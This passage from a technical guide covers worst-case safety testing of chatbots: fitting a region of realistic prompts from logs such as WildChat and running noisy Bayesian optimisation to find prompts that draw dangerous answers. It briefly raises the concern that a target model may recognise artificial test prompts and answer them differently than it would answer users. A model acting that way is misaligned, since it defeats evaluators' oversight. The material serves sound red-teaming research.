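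The two public collections handle personal information differently. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove whole conversations that contained identifying details, which leaves gaps in the region. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues removed the details and kept the conversations, which preserves more of the variety but also more of the personal information. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a commercial detector over a sample of the cleaned WildChat, and it still flagged more than 70% of queries. Some were false alarms, such as program code mistaken for web addresses, but others contained real names, emails and, in one case, a passport number.

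Redaction can also make real prompts look unusual. If every name in the log has been replaced with a blank, a proposed prompt that contains a name may fall outside the estimated region for that reason alone. The tester can avoid this by replacing the real details in the log with invented ones of the same kind, or by redacting each proposed prompt the same way before checking it.

None of this makes a log safe to publish. After Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users described themselves, a language model could still infer country and gender fairly well from the rest of a user's history (scores of 0.86 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect). The estimated region may need protection too, because some of the rules below store a numerical copy of every logged prompt.

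### What counts as one input

The simplest unit is a single message, but some messages, such as "and if she's already had some?", mean nothing by themselves, and about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one exchange. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead use conversation prefixes. A prefix is everything up to the point where the model has to reply, including its earlier replies. They give the target model the prefix and grade only the new reply. WildChat's 1.04 million conversations contain about 2.64 million prefixes, one for each exchange.

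A prefix is more realistic than an isolated message, but the earlier replies in WildChat come from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so a newer target model has to continue a conversation that it might never have produced. Prefixes from the same conversation also overlap. If one is used to fit the region and another to test it, the test will overestimate how well the region covers new prompts, so the tester should keep each conversation, and preferably each user, on one side of the split.

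Using prefixes does not fill gaps in the log. About 67% of the conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had two or fewer user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. They found WildChat much weaker for agentic failures, which arise when a model uses tools and works through many steps, because it contains few conversations in which a model does this. A region fitted to WildChat is therefore little help in judging which long agent sessions are realistic.

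One workable compromise is to search only over the last user message of a logged conversation and keep the earlier exchanges fixed, so that fewer parts of the conversation can become unrealistic.

### Turning a prompt into numbers

A tester could copy the fuel-rod constraints and limit each feature separately, such as length, number of exchanges or share of misspelt words. This works badly with many features. Suppose each limit admits 99.9% of traffic and the features are independent. With 18 features, as many as there were heights on a fuel rod, 0.999¹⁸ of prompts, or 98.2%, satisfy every limit. With 1,000 features, about the size of many embeddings, only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 36.8%, do, so the limits exclude nearly two thirds of real prompts. To admit 99.9% overall, each of the 1,000 limits could exclude only about one prompt in a million, and the tester can't estimate such a limit with any precision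 from a log of a million prompts. Real features are correlated, which usually means that fewer prompts are excluded, but the tester then has no simple formula for how many.

In a normal distribution with many dimensions, unlike one with two or three, almost no points lie near the centre. With 1,024 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, a typical point is about 32 units from the centre and 90% of points are between roughly 30.8 and 33.2. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) plotted the distances of 10,000 embedded texts from their average in 1,024 dimensions, and the distances closely followed this pattern. The texts form a hollow shell, so a point near the average of all prompts is unlike any prompt. A rule that admits everything within a certain distance of the centre would include such points.

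Features may also fail to measure what the tester intends. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several scores for spotting unusual texts, judging each by the chance that it ranks an unusual text above a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One score reached 0.919 on spam messages, but only 0.530 when Saghir compared spam with normal messages of similar length, so it had mostly been measuring length. Length is a legitimate part of realism, but a region based almost entirely on length will include any nonsense of ordinary length. Testers can easily check for this problem by comparing texts of similar length.

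### Rules for membership

| Rule | Realistic prompts it tends to exclude | Unrealistic prompts it tends to admit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt pool | Everything nobody has typed yet | Almost none, apart from scripts and spam in the log |
| Pool plus small edits | New kinds of request | Edits that sound wrong or combine details no user would |
| Density or nearest-neighbour threshold | Rare topics and languages | Odd wording on a common topic |
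| One-class classifier | Whatever its reference data left out | Subtle oddities |
| Language-model likelihood | Typing errors, slang, rare names | Bland or repetitive text |
| Real-versus-generated classifier | Careful, well-organised messages | Absurd requests in a casual style |

**A fixed prompt pool** contains only logged prompts, so nobody can dismiss its results as contrived. The pool is simple to search because it is a finite list, but the search can find only the worst logged prompt.

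The tester can extend the pool of logged prompts with small edits, such as changing the medicine in a question or adding that the child has been sick. The number of changed words is a poor measure of an edit's size, because deleting the single word "not" reverses a request, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Small edits also add up, so any limit on their size should be measured from the logged original rather than from the previous edit.

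The method used to edit a prompt also affects how realistic it looks. In *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), people ranked three prompts by how likely a human was to have written them: a real one, one written by a language model and one made by filling in a template. The real prompt came first 39.2% of the time, the model's 36.1% and the templated one 24.7%. This suggests letting a language model rewrite the whole message instead of slotting new words into a fixed sentence. The paper also raises the concern that a target model may recognise an artificial prompt and answer it differently than it would answer a user.

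**A nearest-neighbour rule** admits a prompt if its embedding is close enough to, for example, its tenth-nearest logged prompt. It serves a similar purpose to the fuel-rod density estimate but needs no bandwidths. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared methods for finding texts that do not belong in a collection. With embeddings from large language models, deep-learning methods did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbours, and the quality of the embedding mattered a great deal. Improving the embedding is therefore probably worthwhile before trying a more elaborate rule.

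Distances can still rank unusual texts as more normal than normal ones. Saghir shows why by splitting a group's average squared distance from the reference centre into the squared distance of the group's own centre and the group's spread around that centre. Suppose normal texts are centred on the reference and have a spread of 10, while a group of unusual texts has its centre at a squared distance of 2 and a spread of 5. The average squared distance is then 7 for the unusual texts and 10 for the normal ones.

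This happened with hateful tweets. A classifier trained on labelled examples separated them from other tweets with a success rate of 0.644, but distance from the centre, using the same features, scored 0.444, which is worse than guessing. A ten-nearest-neighbour distance also failed on ironic tweets. Distance from the centre worked well on spam and jailbreaks, and ordinary embeddings may behave differently from Saghir's features, which describe how a small language model processes a text from layer to layer. Still, a tester should try the rule on some obviously unrealistic prompts before trusting it.

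**A one-class classifier** learns a boundary around a set of examples using only examples from inside it. The most common type, the one-class support vector machine, has a setting, ν, that caps the share of training examples left outside the boundary. Ganguly and colleagues train it on nearest-neighbour features from three embeddings, such as how many reference prompts have the new prompt among their nearest neighbours. When they set it to catch 95% of a benchmark of offensive tweets, it flagged 2% of safe prompts, while most older distance methods flagged more than 90%. On XSTest, where harmful prompts closely resemble harmless ones, it flagged 88% of safe prompts.

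The good results are less relevant here than they may seem. The reference data were about 40,000 curated instructions rather than a log, and a tweet differs from an instruction in many ways besides being offensive. Some of the features also depend on the other prompts in the same batch, so a prompt could be realistic in one batch and unrealistic in another, which is awkward for a search that proposes one prompt at a time. Most importantly, Ganguly and colleagues want harmful prompts to fall outside the boundary, but a tester needs to include the harmful prompts that users send. A region fitted only to safe prompts would exclude much of what the search is meant to find.

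**A likelihood threshold** admits a prompt if a language model trained on the log gives it a high enough probability, normally averaged per token so that long prompts are not at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues used the same quantity to compare whole collections. They trained a model on each collection and measured how well it predicted the others. The model trained on WildChat predicted two of the other collections better than every model except the one trained on the collection being predicted.

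Very probable text need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads. Yet that sequence has a probability of only about 1 in 38,000, and nearly every actual sequence contains some tails, usually about ten. A rule that sets only a minimum probability admits the all-heads sequence, and it can likewise admit a prompt that repeats one stock phrase over and over. Adding an upper limit helps exclude such prompts, but it doesn't stop the rule from excluding the parent's message, which scores badly because of typing errors.

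**A real-versus-generated classifier** is trained on logged prompts and prompts that a generator has written. With equal numbers of both, the ideal classifier estimates p/(p + q), where p is the density of real prompts at a given point and q is the density of generated ones. A high value therefore means that real users write such prompts more often than this generator does, though they may still write them rarely. Where p and q are both tiny, the classifier's output is close to arbitrary.

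These classifiers can be very accurate, partly because generated conversations differ from real ones in simple ways. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat users wrote 113 words per message on average, while a model trained to imitate them wrote 86. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) trained a classifier on 19 features of a user's behaviour in airline-service dialogues. It ranked a real dialogue above a simulated one 99.8% of the time, relying mostly on style and pacing, such as how often the user wrote very short messages. *ConvApparel* (2026) instructs a language-model judge to treat well-formed sentences, perfect memory and consistently rational behaviour as signs of a simulated user.

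If the classifier counts short, untidy messages as human, the search can make a bizarre request look realistic by writing it untidily. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a simulator to convince a language-model judge, and warns that the simulator may learn the judge's blind spots instead of becoming more human. One response is to retrain the classifier as the generator changes, as *DIAL* (2025) does with each new version of its simulator. A tester could likewise retrain the classifier on the prompts the search has proposed.

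Another problem is that the classifier estimates whether a prompt looks user-written or generated, while the tester wants to know whether a user might plausibly send it. The classifier can therefore reject a language model's message for being too tidy, even if a user might plausibly send it.

On this evidence, a reasonable starting point is to have a language model rewrite logged prompts within a fixed distance of the originals, then filter the rewrites with a nearest-neighbour threshold. The real-versus-generated classifier seems more useful for giving warnings than for defining the region's boundary.

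### Setting the threshold

All the rules except the fixed pool need a cut-off. A simple way to choose one is to give realism scores to m logged prompts that were not used to fit the rule, and take the k-th lowest score as the cut-off. The m scores divide the scale into m + 1 gaps, and a new prompt from the same traffic is equally likely to land in any of them. Since k of the gaps lie below the cut-off, the expected share of new prompts that the rule excludes is k/(m + 1).

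With m = 9,999 and k = 10, that share is 0.1%. A service that receives 100 million prompts a day would still have 100,000 of them outside the region. The 0.1% figure is an average over possible held-out samples. For 95% of samples of this size, the true share will be between about 0.05% and 0.17%.

The excluded prompts are the strangest ones, and a model may well be more likely to fail on strange prompts. Suppose a dangerous answer occurs on one prompt in 100,000, or 1,000 times a day on this service. The excluded 0.1% contains 100 times as many prompts, so all of the failures could fall within it, and even a flawless search of the region would then miss them.

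Loosening the threshold admits more of these prompts, and it can never lower the true maximum, because the larger region contains everything in the smaller one. But the calculation above covers only one kind of error, which is leaving out real traffic. A region that contained every possible string would avoid that error completely, and the search would then return the cipher or the page of symbols that the region was supposed to rule out.

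Unrealistic prompts in the region are a bigger problem when searching for a maximum than when estimating an average. If one admitted prompt in 1,000 is unrealistic, the average score over the region will hardly change, but the maximum might come from that prompt, because the search looks for high scores even where the boundary is wrong. The tester therefore needs a separate check for whether the region is too loose. One option is to mix the search's highest-scoring prompts with logged ones and ask people, who don't know which are which, whether a user might have sent them. This is more informative than checking random prompts from the region, because the search does not pick its prompts at random.

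### Estimating what the log has never seen

The log also gives some indication of how much is missing from it. Sort its prompts into types, so that prompts making essentially the same request belong together. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, is

probability that the next prompt is of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of prompts).

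We can see why by removing one prompt at random from the log and treating it as the next one to arrive. Its type is missing from the remaining prompts only if it was the sole example. The share of prompts for which this is true is the number of types seen once divided by the number of prompts.

If 60,000 types of prompt occur exactly once in a log of 1,000,000 prompts, about 6% of new prompts will be of types that are not in the log. At 100 million prompts a day, that is about 6 million a day. A fixed pool has no examples of these types, but a nearest-neighbour rule may still admit many of them if they are close enough to prompts in the log.

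The answer depends a lot on what counts as a type. If prompts must match word for word to count as the same type, most types occur once and the estimate is close to 100%. If the types are broad subjects such as "health" and "travel", the estimate is close to zero. The tester should make the types about as narrow as the failures of interest. For example, a question about a child's dose should count as a different type from one about the dose after vomiting and a second syrup if the model might answer one safely and the other dangerously.

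Repeated prompts make the log look more complete than it is. Suppose 39% of the million prompts are copies of templates, as in WildChat-4.8M, and none of the 60,000 single examples is among them. Removing the copies raises the estimate from 6% to 60,000/610,000, or 9.8%. The formula also assumes that prompts are independent draws from one stable population, but fifty variations of the same request from one person are not independent.

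### Testing the region on later weeks

The threshold calculation has the same weakness, because it applies only to new traffic that resembles the held-out prompts. A random hold-out sample hides the difference between the two. It comes from the same weeks as the rest of the log and shares its users, templates and news stories, so the region will cover it easily. The region will be used on later prompts, many from people who are not in the log. Hicke and Tomlinson found that changes in how people used Copilot came mainly from new users with different habits, since existing users changed little.

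A fairer test holds out the latest weeks. With a year of logs, the tester could fit the rule on the first 40 weeks, set the threshold on the next four, and count how many prompts from the last eight fall outside the region. If the threshold was meant to exclude 0.1% of prompts, about 10 of 9,999 later prompts should fall outside. Chance could easily raise that count to 15 and occasionally to 20, but 40 would mean that the region is out of date or was too tight to begin with.

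The tester should then read the excluded prompts. Some will be spam or the output of a script, and excluding them does no harm. Others will be ordinary requests about a new product or event, and the region needs to expand to cover them. Counting exclusions separately for each language, for short and long prompts, and for new users also helps. If 1% of traffic is in one language and the region excludes 5% of it, those prompts add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall excluded share, which is easy to miss in the total.

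## Choosing the next prompt when scores are noisy

So far we have assumed that the same prompt always gets the same score. With a chatbot this usually fails in two places. The target model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt safely one minute and dangerously the next. A grader that is itself a language model may also give the same response different scores on different runs. (It may make the same mistake every time too, but repeating a test does nothing about that.)

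The score from one test of prompt x is y = f(x) + ε, where f(x) is the average score x would get over endless repeats and ε is random noise with standard deviation τ. Scores in this section run from 0 to 1.

The two sources of noise call for different spending. Let responses to a prompt vary with standard deviation σᵣ and gradings of one response with standard deviation σ_g. If the tester draws R responses and grades each one G times, the average score has variance

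σᵣ²/R + σ_g²/(RG).

Suppose the standard deviation is σᵣ = 0.3 between responses and σ_g = 0.1 between gradings of the same response. The average score then has a standard deviation of 0.30 if one response is graded ten times, and 0.10 if ten responses are graded once each. Sampling new responses is normally better because it reduces both kinds of noise, unless generating a response takes far more resources than grading one.

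The word "noise" is slightly misleading, because a dangerous response is a real output that the model could also give a user, not a measurement error. The tester should therefore keep every dangerous response, even when its prompt has a low average score and the search moves on to other prompts.

### Why the best score so far misleads

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts that all have a true average score of 0.3, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The highest score will be about 0.62 on average, even though the prompt that produced it has the same true average as the rest.

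The surrogate can account for noisy scores with a standard correction, given by Frazier, that adds the noise variance τ² to the diagonal of the kernel table. K + τ²I then replaces K in the formulas for the posterior mean and variance, where I is the identity matrix. With this change, the prediction no longer passes through the observed scores, and some uncertainty remains at prompts already tested. For example, if the prior mean is 0.3, the prior and noise standard deviations are both 0.2, and a single test scores 0.9, the posterior mean for that prompt is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

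Expected improvement also needs a reference score to beat, so correcting the surrogate is not enough. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* that if this reference is the best observed score, one lucky test may push it above the true maximum, and later tests can never lower it. As the surrogate becomes more certain, every candidate's predicted score then falls many standard deviations below the reference. Expected improvement depends less and less on predicted scores, and the search increasingly tests the prompts whose scores are most uncertain.

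### Other targets and other rules

The simplest remedy is to replace the best observation with the best posterior mean, which can fall if later scores are lower than expected. The tester can take the maximum over the whole input region or only over tested prompts, which requires less computation. This method treats that maximum as known, although it is only an estimate. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, call the method a reasonable heuristic but found that it often clusters its tests and explores too little.

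Bachoc and colleagues encourage exploration by raising the target. They search for a maximum, so in our notation the target is

T = (highest posterior mean among tested inputs) + 2τ.

For example, suppose the best posterior mean is 0.60 and two prompts are untested. Prompt A has a predicted score of 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and prompt B has 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20. Both predictions are one standard deviation below 0.60, so their expected improvements are proportional to their standard deviations. B's is 0.0167, four times A's 0.0042. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the shifted target is 0.70, which is three standard deviations above A's prediction and one and a half above B's. The expected improvements fall to 0.00002 for A and 0.0059 for B. B's is now about 300 times A's, so the shift strongly favours uncertain prompts.

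Bachoc and colleagues also justify the factor of 2 by the custom in nuclear safety of penalising random simulation results with a 5% or 95% quantile. On the fuel rods the shift was probably small. If the simulator's noise was close to the 0.0005 they used to imitate it, the target moved by 0.001, while the eventual gains over the log were 0.006 and 0.014. Chatbot scores can be far noisier. If a prompt fails 60% of the time on a yes-or-no score, a single test has a standard deviation of 0.49, which would put the target at 1.58 on a scale that ends at 1. A tester who averages 25 responses per prompt can use the standard deviation of the average, 0.098, which gives a more sensible target of 0.80. Even so, a target that stays a fixed distance above the best estimate should eventually push the search towards pure exploration, as Wang and colleagues describe, though perhaps not within a few hundred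 tests.

Augmented expected improvement leaves the target near the best estimate and discounts candidates about which there is little left to learn:

AEI(x) = EI(x) × (1 − τ / √(τ² + s²(x))).

The multiplier is close to 1 when the surrogate's uncertainty is much larger than the noise, and close to 0 when the uncertainty is much smaller. The record is the posterior mean of the tested prompt with the highest value of m − c·s, so a prompt with a high but uncertain estimate may not qualify. The choice of c is a matter of judgement. mlr3mbo's *Acquisition Function Augmented Expected Improvement* sets it to 1 by default, while the code by Picheny and Ginsbourger, in *Augmented Expected Improvement*, uses a 75% quantile, which gives 0.67. Letham and colleagues object that the multiplier is not derived from any stated goal and is justified mainly by good results.

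Their own rule deals directly with the uncertainty about the record. Let **f** stand for the unknown true scores of all tested prompts. Noisy expected improvement is

NEI(x) = ∫ EI(x | **f**) p(**f** | data) d**f**.

In practice, a program draws one plausible set of true scores from the surrogate and computes ordinary expected improvement as if those scores were exact. It repeats this for many draws and averages the results. Letham and colleagues spread the draws evenly instead of at random, and located the best candidate as accurately with 16 draws as with 50 random ones.

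Suppose the leading prompt's true score is equally likely to be 0.50 or 0.70, and learning it would not change the predictions for A and B. At 0.50, A is already ahead of the record, and its expected improvement is 0.0542, compared with 0.0396 for B. At 0.70, the expected improvements are those for the shifted target. A now ranks first, with an average of 0.0271 compared with 0.0227 for B.

The knowledge gradient starts from a different question, namely how much a test is likely to raise the best posterior mean anywhere in the region:

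KG(x) = E[max m₍ₙ₊₁₎ − max m₍ₙ₎ | the next test is x].

Frazier describes how to estimate the value of testing a prompt x by simulation. Each simulation draws a possible score for x, updates the surrogate, and records the increase in its highest mean. The estimate is the average increase over many simulations. A test can be valuable even if x scores badly, because the result may change the predictions for other prompts. Scott and colleagues' version considers only the means of tested prompts, and Frazier argues that this is the most natural extension of expected improvement to noisy scores. It suits a tester who will report only prompts they have tried.

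The table applies each rule to A and B, assuming a noise standard deviation of 0.05 and no correlation between the prompts. For augmented expected improvement, the record stays at 0.60.

| Rule | Prompt A | Prompt B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement over the best posterior mean | 0.0042 | 0.0167 | 4 |
| Target raised by two noise deviations | 0.00002 | 0.0059 | about 300 |
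| Augmented expected improvement | 0.0012 | 0.0126 | 10 |
| Average over a true record of 0.50 or 0.70 | 0.0271 | 0.0227 | 0.8 |
| Knowledge gradient | 0.0013 | 0.0152 | 12 |

Four of the rules would select B to test next, but they differ greatly in how much a prompt's predicted score would have to change to alter that choice.

### Comparisons and convergence results

The usual starting point is a 2013 benchmark by Victor Picheny and colleagues. Letham and colleagues report that augmented expected improvement and the knowledge gradient generally performed best in that benchmark, and Wang and colleagues add that the best observation did relatively poorly.

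Letham and colleagues ran their own comparison on four artificial problems with noisy constraints, repeating each search 100 times with 50 tests per search. Noisy expected improvement consistently found the best solutions, although an entropy-based method equalled it on one problem. Part of its advantage may come from how it handles the constraints. The comparison left out augmented expected improvement and the knowledge gradient because nobody had adapted them to noisy constraints, so we can't use it to rank those two against noisy expected improvement. The researchers also gave every method the true noise variance, which someone testing a chatbot would have to estimate.

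They then used the rule on live systems at Facebook. In one experiment, they tuned six settings of a ranking system, where the measurement error was about as large as the effects. After testing 31 initial configurations, they used the rule to choose three more, and one of these beat both the existing system and every initial configuration while satisfying the constraint. This is encouraging for noisy problems, but six numerical settings are much easier to search than prompts.

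Proofs for expected improvement with noisy observations came later than experiments. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (Wang, Wang and Chiang, 2025) established the first asymptotic error bound. The later paper by Wang and colleagues studies cumulative regret, the sum of how far each tested input falls short of the true optimum. An algorithm is "no-regret" if the average shortfall per test tends to zero. Wang and colleagues prove this for both versions of the best posterior mean, with either the squared exponential or the Matérn kernel. For the best observation, they prove a weaker result. Either the average shortfall tends to zero, or the amount by which the best observation falls short of the true optimum has a rapidly shrinking upper bound. That bound still allows noise to push the best observation beyond the true optimum.

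For practical use, they recommend choosing the tested input with the best posterior mean, because its guarantee is only slightly weaker and it avoids an extra search over the whole region. They say the input with the best observation may be good enough when noise is low and the user wants a single best input. This fits their experiments, in which all three choices performed similarly at the lowest noise level.

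These proofs do not guarantee good results from a few thousand prompts. For the squared exponential kernel with d variables, the bound on cumulative regret after n tests grows as n^(3/4) times (log n)^((d+2)/2). With 20 variables, the corresponding bound on average regret per test rises until about 10¹⁹ tests before falling. The proofs also assume that the score function is a random draw from the tester's Gaussian process and that the noise is normal with the same variance everywhere. They give a good reason to avoid using the best observation, but little information about how close a real search has come to the worst prompt.

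### When to repeat a prompt

When scores are noisy, the tester has to choose between trying a new prompt and repeating an old one. The knowledge gradient can compare the two. Suppose the leading prompt's estimate of 0.60 has a standard deviation of 0.10. Testing it once more is worth 0.0161, slightly more than testing B. The gain comes from the cases in which the leading prompt's estimate drops below 0.55 and the tester switches to A.

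Noisy expected improvement never repeats an input, because each draw treats the scores of tested inputs as exact. Letham and colleagues point out that testing close neighbours also reduces uncertainty about the original input. This relies on the kernel's assumption that nearby inputs have similar scores, which is reasonable for server settings. If a small rewording changes the model's answer, a neighbour's score may not predict the original's well, but repeating the original prompt always gives information about its score.

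The noise itself can differ between prompts. The model may refuse one request every time and answer another in many ways. Yes-or-no scores make this unavoidable. If a grader gives 1 to a harmful response and 0 to any other, then f(x) is the prompt's failure rate p, and the average of r independent repeats has variance

p(1 − p)/r.

The result of a single pass/fail test has a standard deviation of 0.50 for a prompt that fails half the time and 0.14 for one that fails 2% of the time. A surrogate that assumes the same noise level for all prompts will therefore underestimate the uncertainty for prompts that fail half the time and overestimate it for those that almost never fail.

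The surrogate can account for noise that differs between prompts by adding each prompt's noise variance, divided by its number of repeats, to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017) note in *Replication or exploration?* that the surrogate can then use one average score per prompt and make exactly the same predictions as it would from the separate scores. With 200 prompts tested ten times each, the main calculation takes about a thousandth of the computation needed for 2,000 separate scores.

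The observed variance can be too low when a prompt has been tested only a few times. If a prompt has produced no failures in five tries, the observed variance is zero, and the surrogate would treat its failure rate as exactly known. Adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success gives a more cautious estimate, with a failure rate of 1/7 and a variance of 0.12 per test. Another option is to model a hidden function g(x) and set the failure rate to Φ(g(x)), which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1. The posterior must then be approximated, and the simple formula for expected improvement no longer applies to the failure rate.

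Some methods set the number of repeats by a formula. *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* (2023) repeats noisier inputs more often so that every average is equally noisy. For the average to have a standard deviation of 0.1, a prompt with a failure rate of 0.5 needs 25 responses and one with a rate of 0.02 needs two. The tester doesn't know these rates beforehand, so it makes sense to start with a few responses and add more as the estimated rate becomes clearer. *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (2025) repeats an input until the surrogate's variance there has fallen by a chosen share, such as 20%. By the corrected variance formula, this takes at least τ²/(4s²) repeats. For a failure rate near 0.2, τ is 0.4, so the rule requires four repeats when s is 0.1 and 16 when s is 0.05, although the paper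 sets a maximum of ten.

Binois and colleagues show that the choice between repeating a test and trying a new input also depends on the noise at untested inputs. In their example, two possible noise patterns agree at all five tested inputs, but the best next test is a repeat under one pattern and a new input under the other. Their goal, however, is an accurate surrogate over the whole region. In a worst-case search, measuring a harmless prompt precisely is of little use, so most repeats can go to the prompts that look worst.

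For example, a tester might have 100 tests and a pool of 100 prompts. Five of the prompts fail half the time and the other 95 fail 5% of the time, but the tester doesn't know this.

| Plan | Chance that at least one of the five bad prompts fails in the first round, or is included for repeats | What the tester can tell afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 100 once | 97% | About seven prompts have failed once, and most of them are ordinary |
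| Test 10 at random, ten times each | 42% | Bad prompts stand out if any were included |
| Test 60 once, then spend 40 repeats on those that failed | 83% | About four prompts get nine repeats each, which usually separates bad from ordinary |

The percentage for the second plan is the chance that it includes any bad prompt. The third plan tests fewer prompts, so it is more likely to miss the bad ones, but the repeats make a bad prompt easier to recognise. With nine repeats, a bad prompt fails at least three times in 91% of cases and an ordinary one in less than 1%. A surrogate should improve on all three plans if similar prompts have similar failure rates, but we would still have to choose between testing new prompts and repeating earlier ones.

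### Finding the best candidate inside the region

Whichever rule the tester uses, the next step is to find the realistic prompt to which it gives the highest value. With a fixed prompt pool, the tester can find the pool's highest-value prompt exactly by computing the predicted score and uncertainty of every prompt and applying the rule to each. With 1,000 tested prompts and a pool of 100,000, computing the uncertainties takes roughly 10¹¹ multiplications, which is a modest amount of computing compared with generating thousands of model responses.

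A continuous region requires constrained optimisation. For the density region on the fuel rods, the problem is to

maximise EI(α) subject to ρ(α) ≥ T,

where T is the density threshold again. Bachoc and colleagues change coordinates, so that the search automatically respects the requirement that each curve average 1. Frazier has had good results with methods that follow the slope of expected improvement uphill. Such methods find only a local peak, and a density region can consist of separate islands. It is therefore sensible to start from many logged inputs, including isolated ones, and keep the best result.

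The highest-ranked point in embedding space may not correspond to any text. The tester can avoid this problem by ranking a temporary pool of filtered rewrites of logged prompts instead. The quality of these rewrites limits how good the top choice can be, so the tester should generate new ones around promising prompts as the search proceeds.

Sometimes the tester is also unsure whether a prompt belongs to the region, for example because a person must judge whether prompts are realistic and can judge only a few. For such cases, Letham and colleagues describe an older rule that multiplies expected improvement by the probability that the candidate meets the constraints. If B has a 20% chance of being realistic and A a 90% chance, B's value falls from 0.0167 to 0.0033 and A's from 0.0042 to 0.0038, so A is the better test. The rule only helps to choose tests, and the tester still has to establish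 that a prompt is credible before reporting it as the worst credible input.

### Batches and stopping

A tester can usually send many prompts to a chatbot at once. Taking the 50 candidates with the highest expected improvement would waste much of the batch, because they are often near-copies of each other. Parallel expected improvement values a batch of q prompts as a whole:

EI(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max(0, max f(xᵢ) − b)],

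where b is the record. Finding the best batch is hard, so testers often use a shortcut called the constant liar. They choose one prompt, pretend that its score has come back equal to its prediction, update the surrogate, and choose the next. The pretended score removes uncertainty around the first prompt, which pushes the second choice elsewhere. Letham and colleagues average over the possible results of pending tests instead of inventing one, and the same calculation handles noise in completed tests.

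Noise makes it harder to decide when to stop by checking whether the largest expected improvement is small, because that value depends on the target. The 1% rule that Jones and colleagues used gives a threshold of 0.006 in the example with A and B. B's expected improvement is 0.0167 when the target is the best posterior mean, so the search continues. Raising the target lowers it to 0.0059, which stops the search even though the tester raised the target to encourage exploration.

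Large pools are also a problem, because some untested prompts may beat the record even when no single test looks worthwhile. If each of 100,000 untested prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beating the record, ten of them will beat it on average. A better check is to draw complete sets of plausible true scores for a few thousand of the leading candidates and see how far the highest untested score exceeds the record in each set. If the excess is often large, the search has not established a maximum, even though it has no obvious next test. This check still relies on the surrogate, so a budget fixed in advance remains the safer rule.

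Part of that budget should go to retesting the finalists. *Noisy optimization*, a documentation page for the optimisation package mlrMBO, recommends returning the input with the best predicted score instead of the best observed one, and its example sets aside ten final evaluations. For a chatbot, the tester might take the five prompts with the highest posterior means and draw 50 new responses to each. The estimated failure rates should use only the new responses, because the old ones were used to choose the finalists and are likely to include some scores that were high by chance.

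## Bayesian search over prompts: how it is done and what it has found

All the rules for choosing the next test rely on a surrogate that predicts a prompt's score from the scores of similar prompts. For fuel rods, similarity was the distance between two curves, but for prompts the tester has to construct a measure of it. The usual measure works in hundreds of dimensions, many more than Bayesian optimisation traditionally handles. Two groups of researchers have nevertheless used Gaussian processes to find failures in language models, and both found far more than random testing did. Neither was looking for the single worst prompt, so their results are only indirect evidence about a worst-case search.

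### Turning text into something a Gaussian process can use

An embedding often has 768 coordinates or more, and many embedding models scale every embedding to length 1. The squared distance between two prompts is then

d² = 2 − 2c,

where c is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for embeddings at right angles. With the squared exponential kernel and a length-scale of 1, the scores of two paraphrases with c = 0.9 have a correlation of 0.82. For two prompts on different subjects, with c = 0.2, the correlation is 0.20.

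This kernel treats all coordinates alike. Giving each coordinate its own length-scale makes sense for an integrated circuit, where each input is a separate design setting, but the coordinates of an embedding usually have no clear meaning, so a feature such as "mentions a second medicine" is probably spread over many of them.

A linear kernel, which is the inner product of the two embeddings, is simpler still. Using it amounts to predicting the score as a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates.

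The tester can also shorten the embeddings before fitting the surrogate, using principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which the pool's embeddings vary most. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) cut embeddings to 16 coordinates this way in one experiment. The surrogate then has much less to learn, but principal component analysis ignores the scores when it selects directions. It will probably keep subject and language, which account for much of the variation between prompts, but it may discard the detail that separates a safe question about a child's dose from a dangerous one.

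The computation needed to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of scores, so fitting 20,000 scores takes about 8,000 times as much computation as fitting 1,000, and the search has to refit the process after every batch. The search can reduce this work by fitting to a subset of the scores or by using a linear kernel. With a linear kernel, computation grows in proportion to the number of scores times the square of the number of coordinates. For 20,000 scores and 768 coordinates, that is nearly 700 times less computation than the cubic method. Huang and colleagues also give a formula for adding a new score to a linear model without refitting it.

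### Whether Gaussian processes cope with hundreds of dimensions

Researchers disagree about how many dimensions standard Bayesian optimisation can handle. *Regional Expected Improvement for Efficient Trust Region Selection in High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Namura and Takemori, 2025) puts the limit at about 10, below Frazier's 20. Others have recently had good results with thousands.

Part of the explanation is that the usual starting values suit only problems with few dimensions. The average squared distance between two random points in a cube with sides of length 1 is D/6, where D is the number of dimensions, so in 768 dimensions it is 128. With a length-scale of 1, the correlation between two such points is about 10⁻⁵⁶. The surrogate then treats all inputs as unrelated, so testing one gives no information about the others.

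Fitting the length-scale doesn't necessarily fix this. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) shows that the usual fitting procedure, which follows the slope of the likelihood, can get stuck. When all the correlations are practically zero, a slightly longer length-scale makes no measurable difference to the likelihood, so the computed slope is zero and the length-scale stays where it started. A prior that favours long length-scales avoids this problem.

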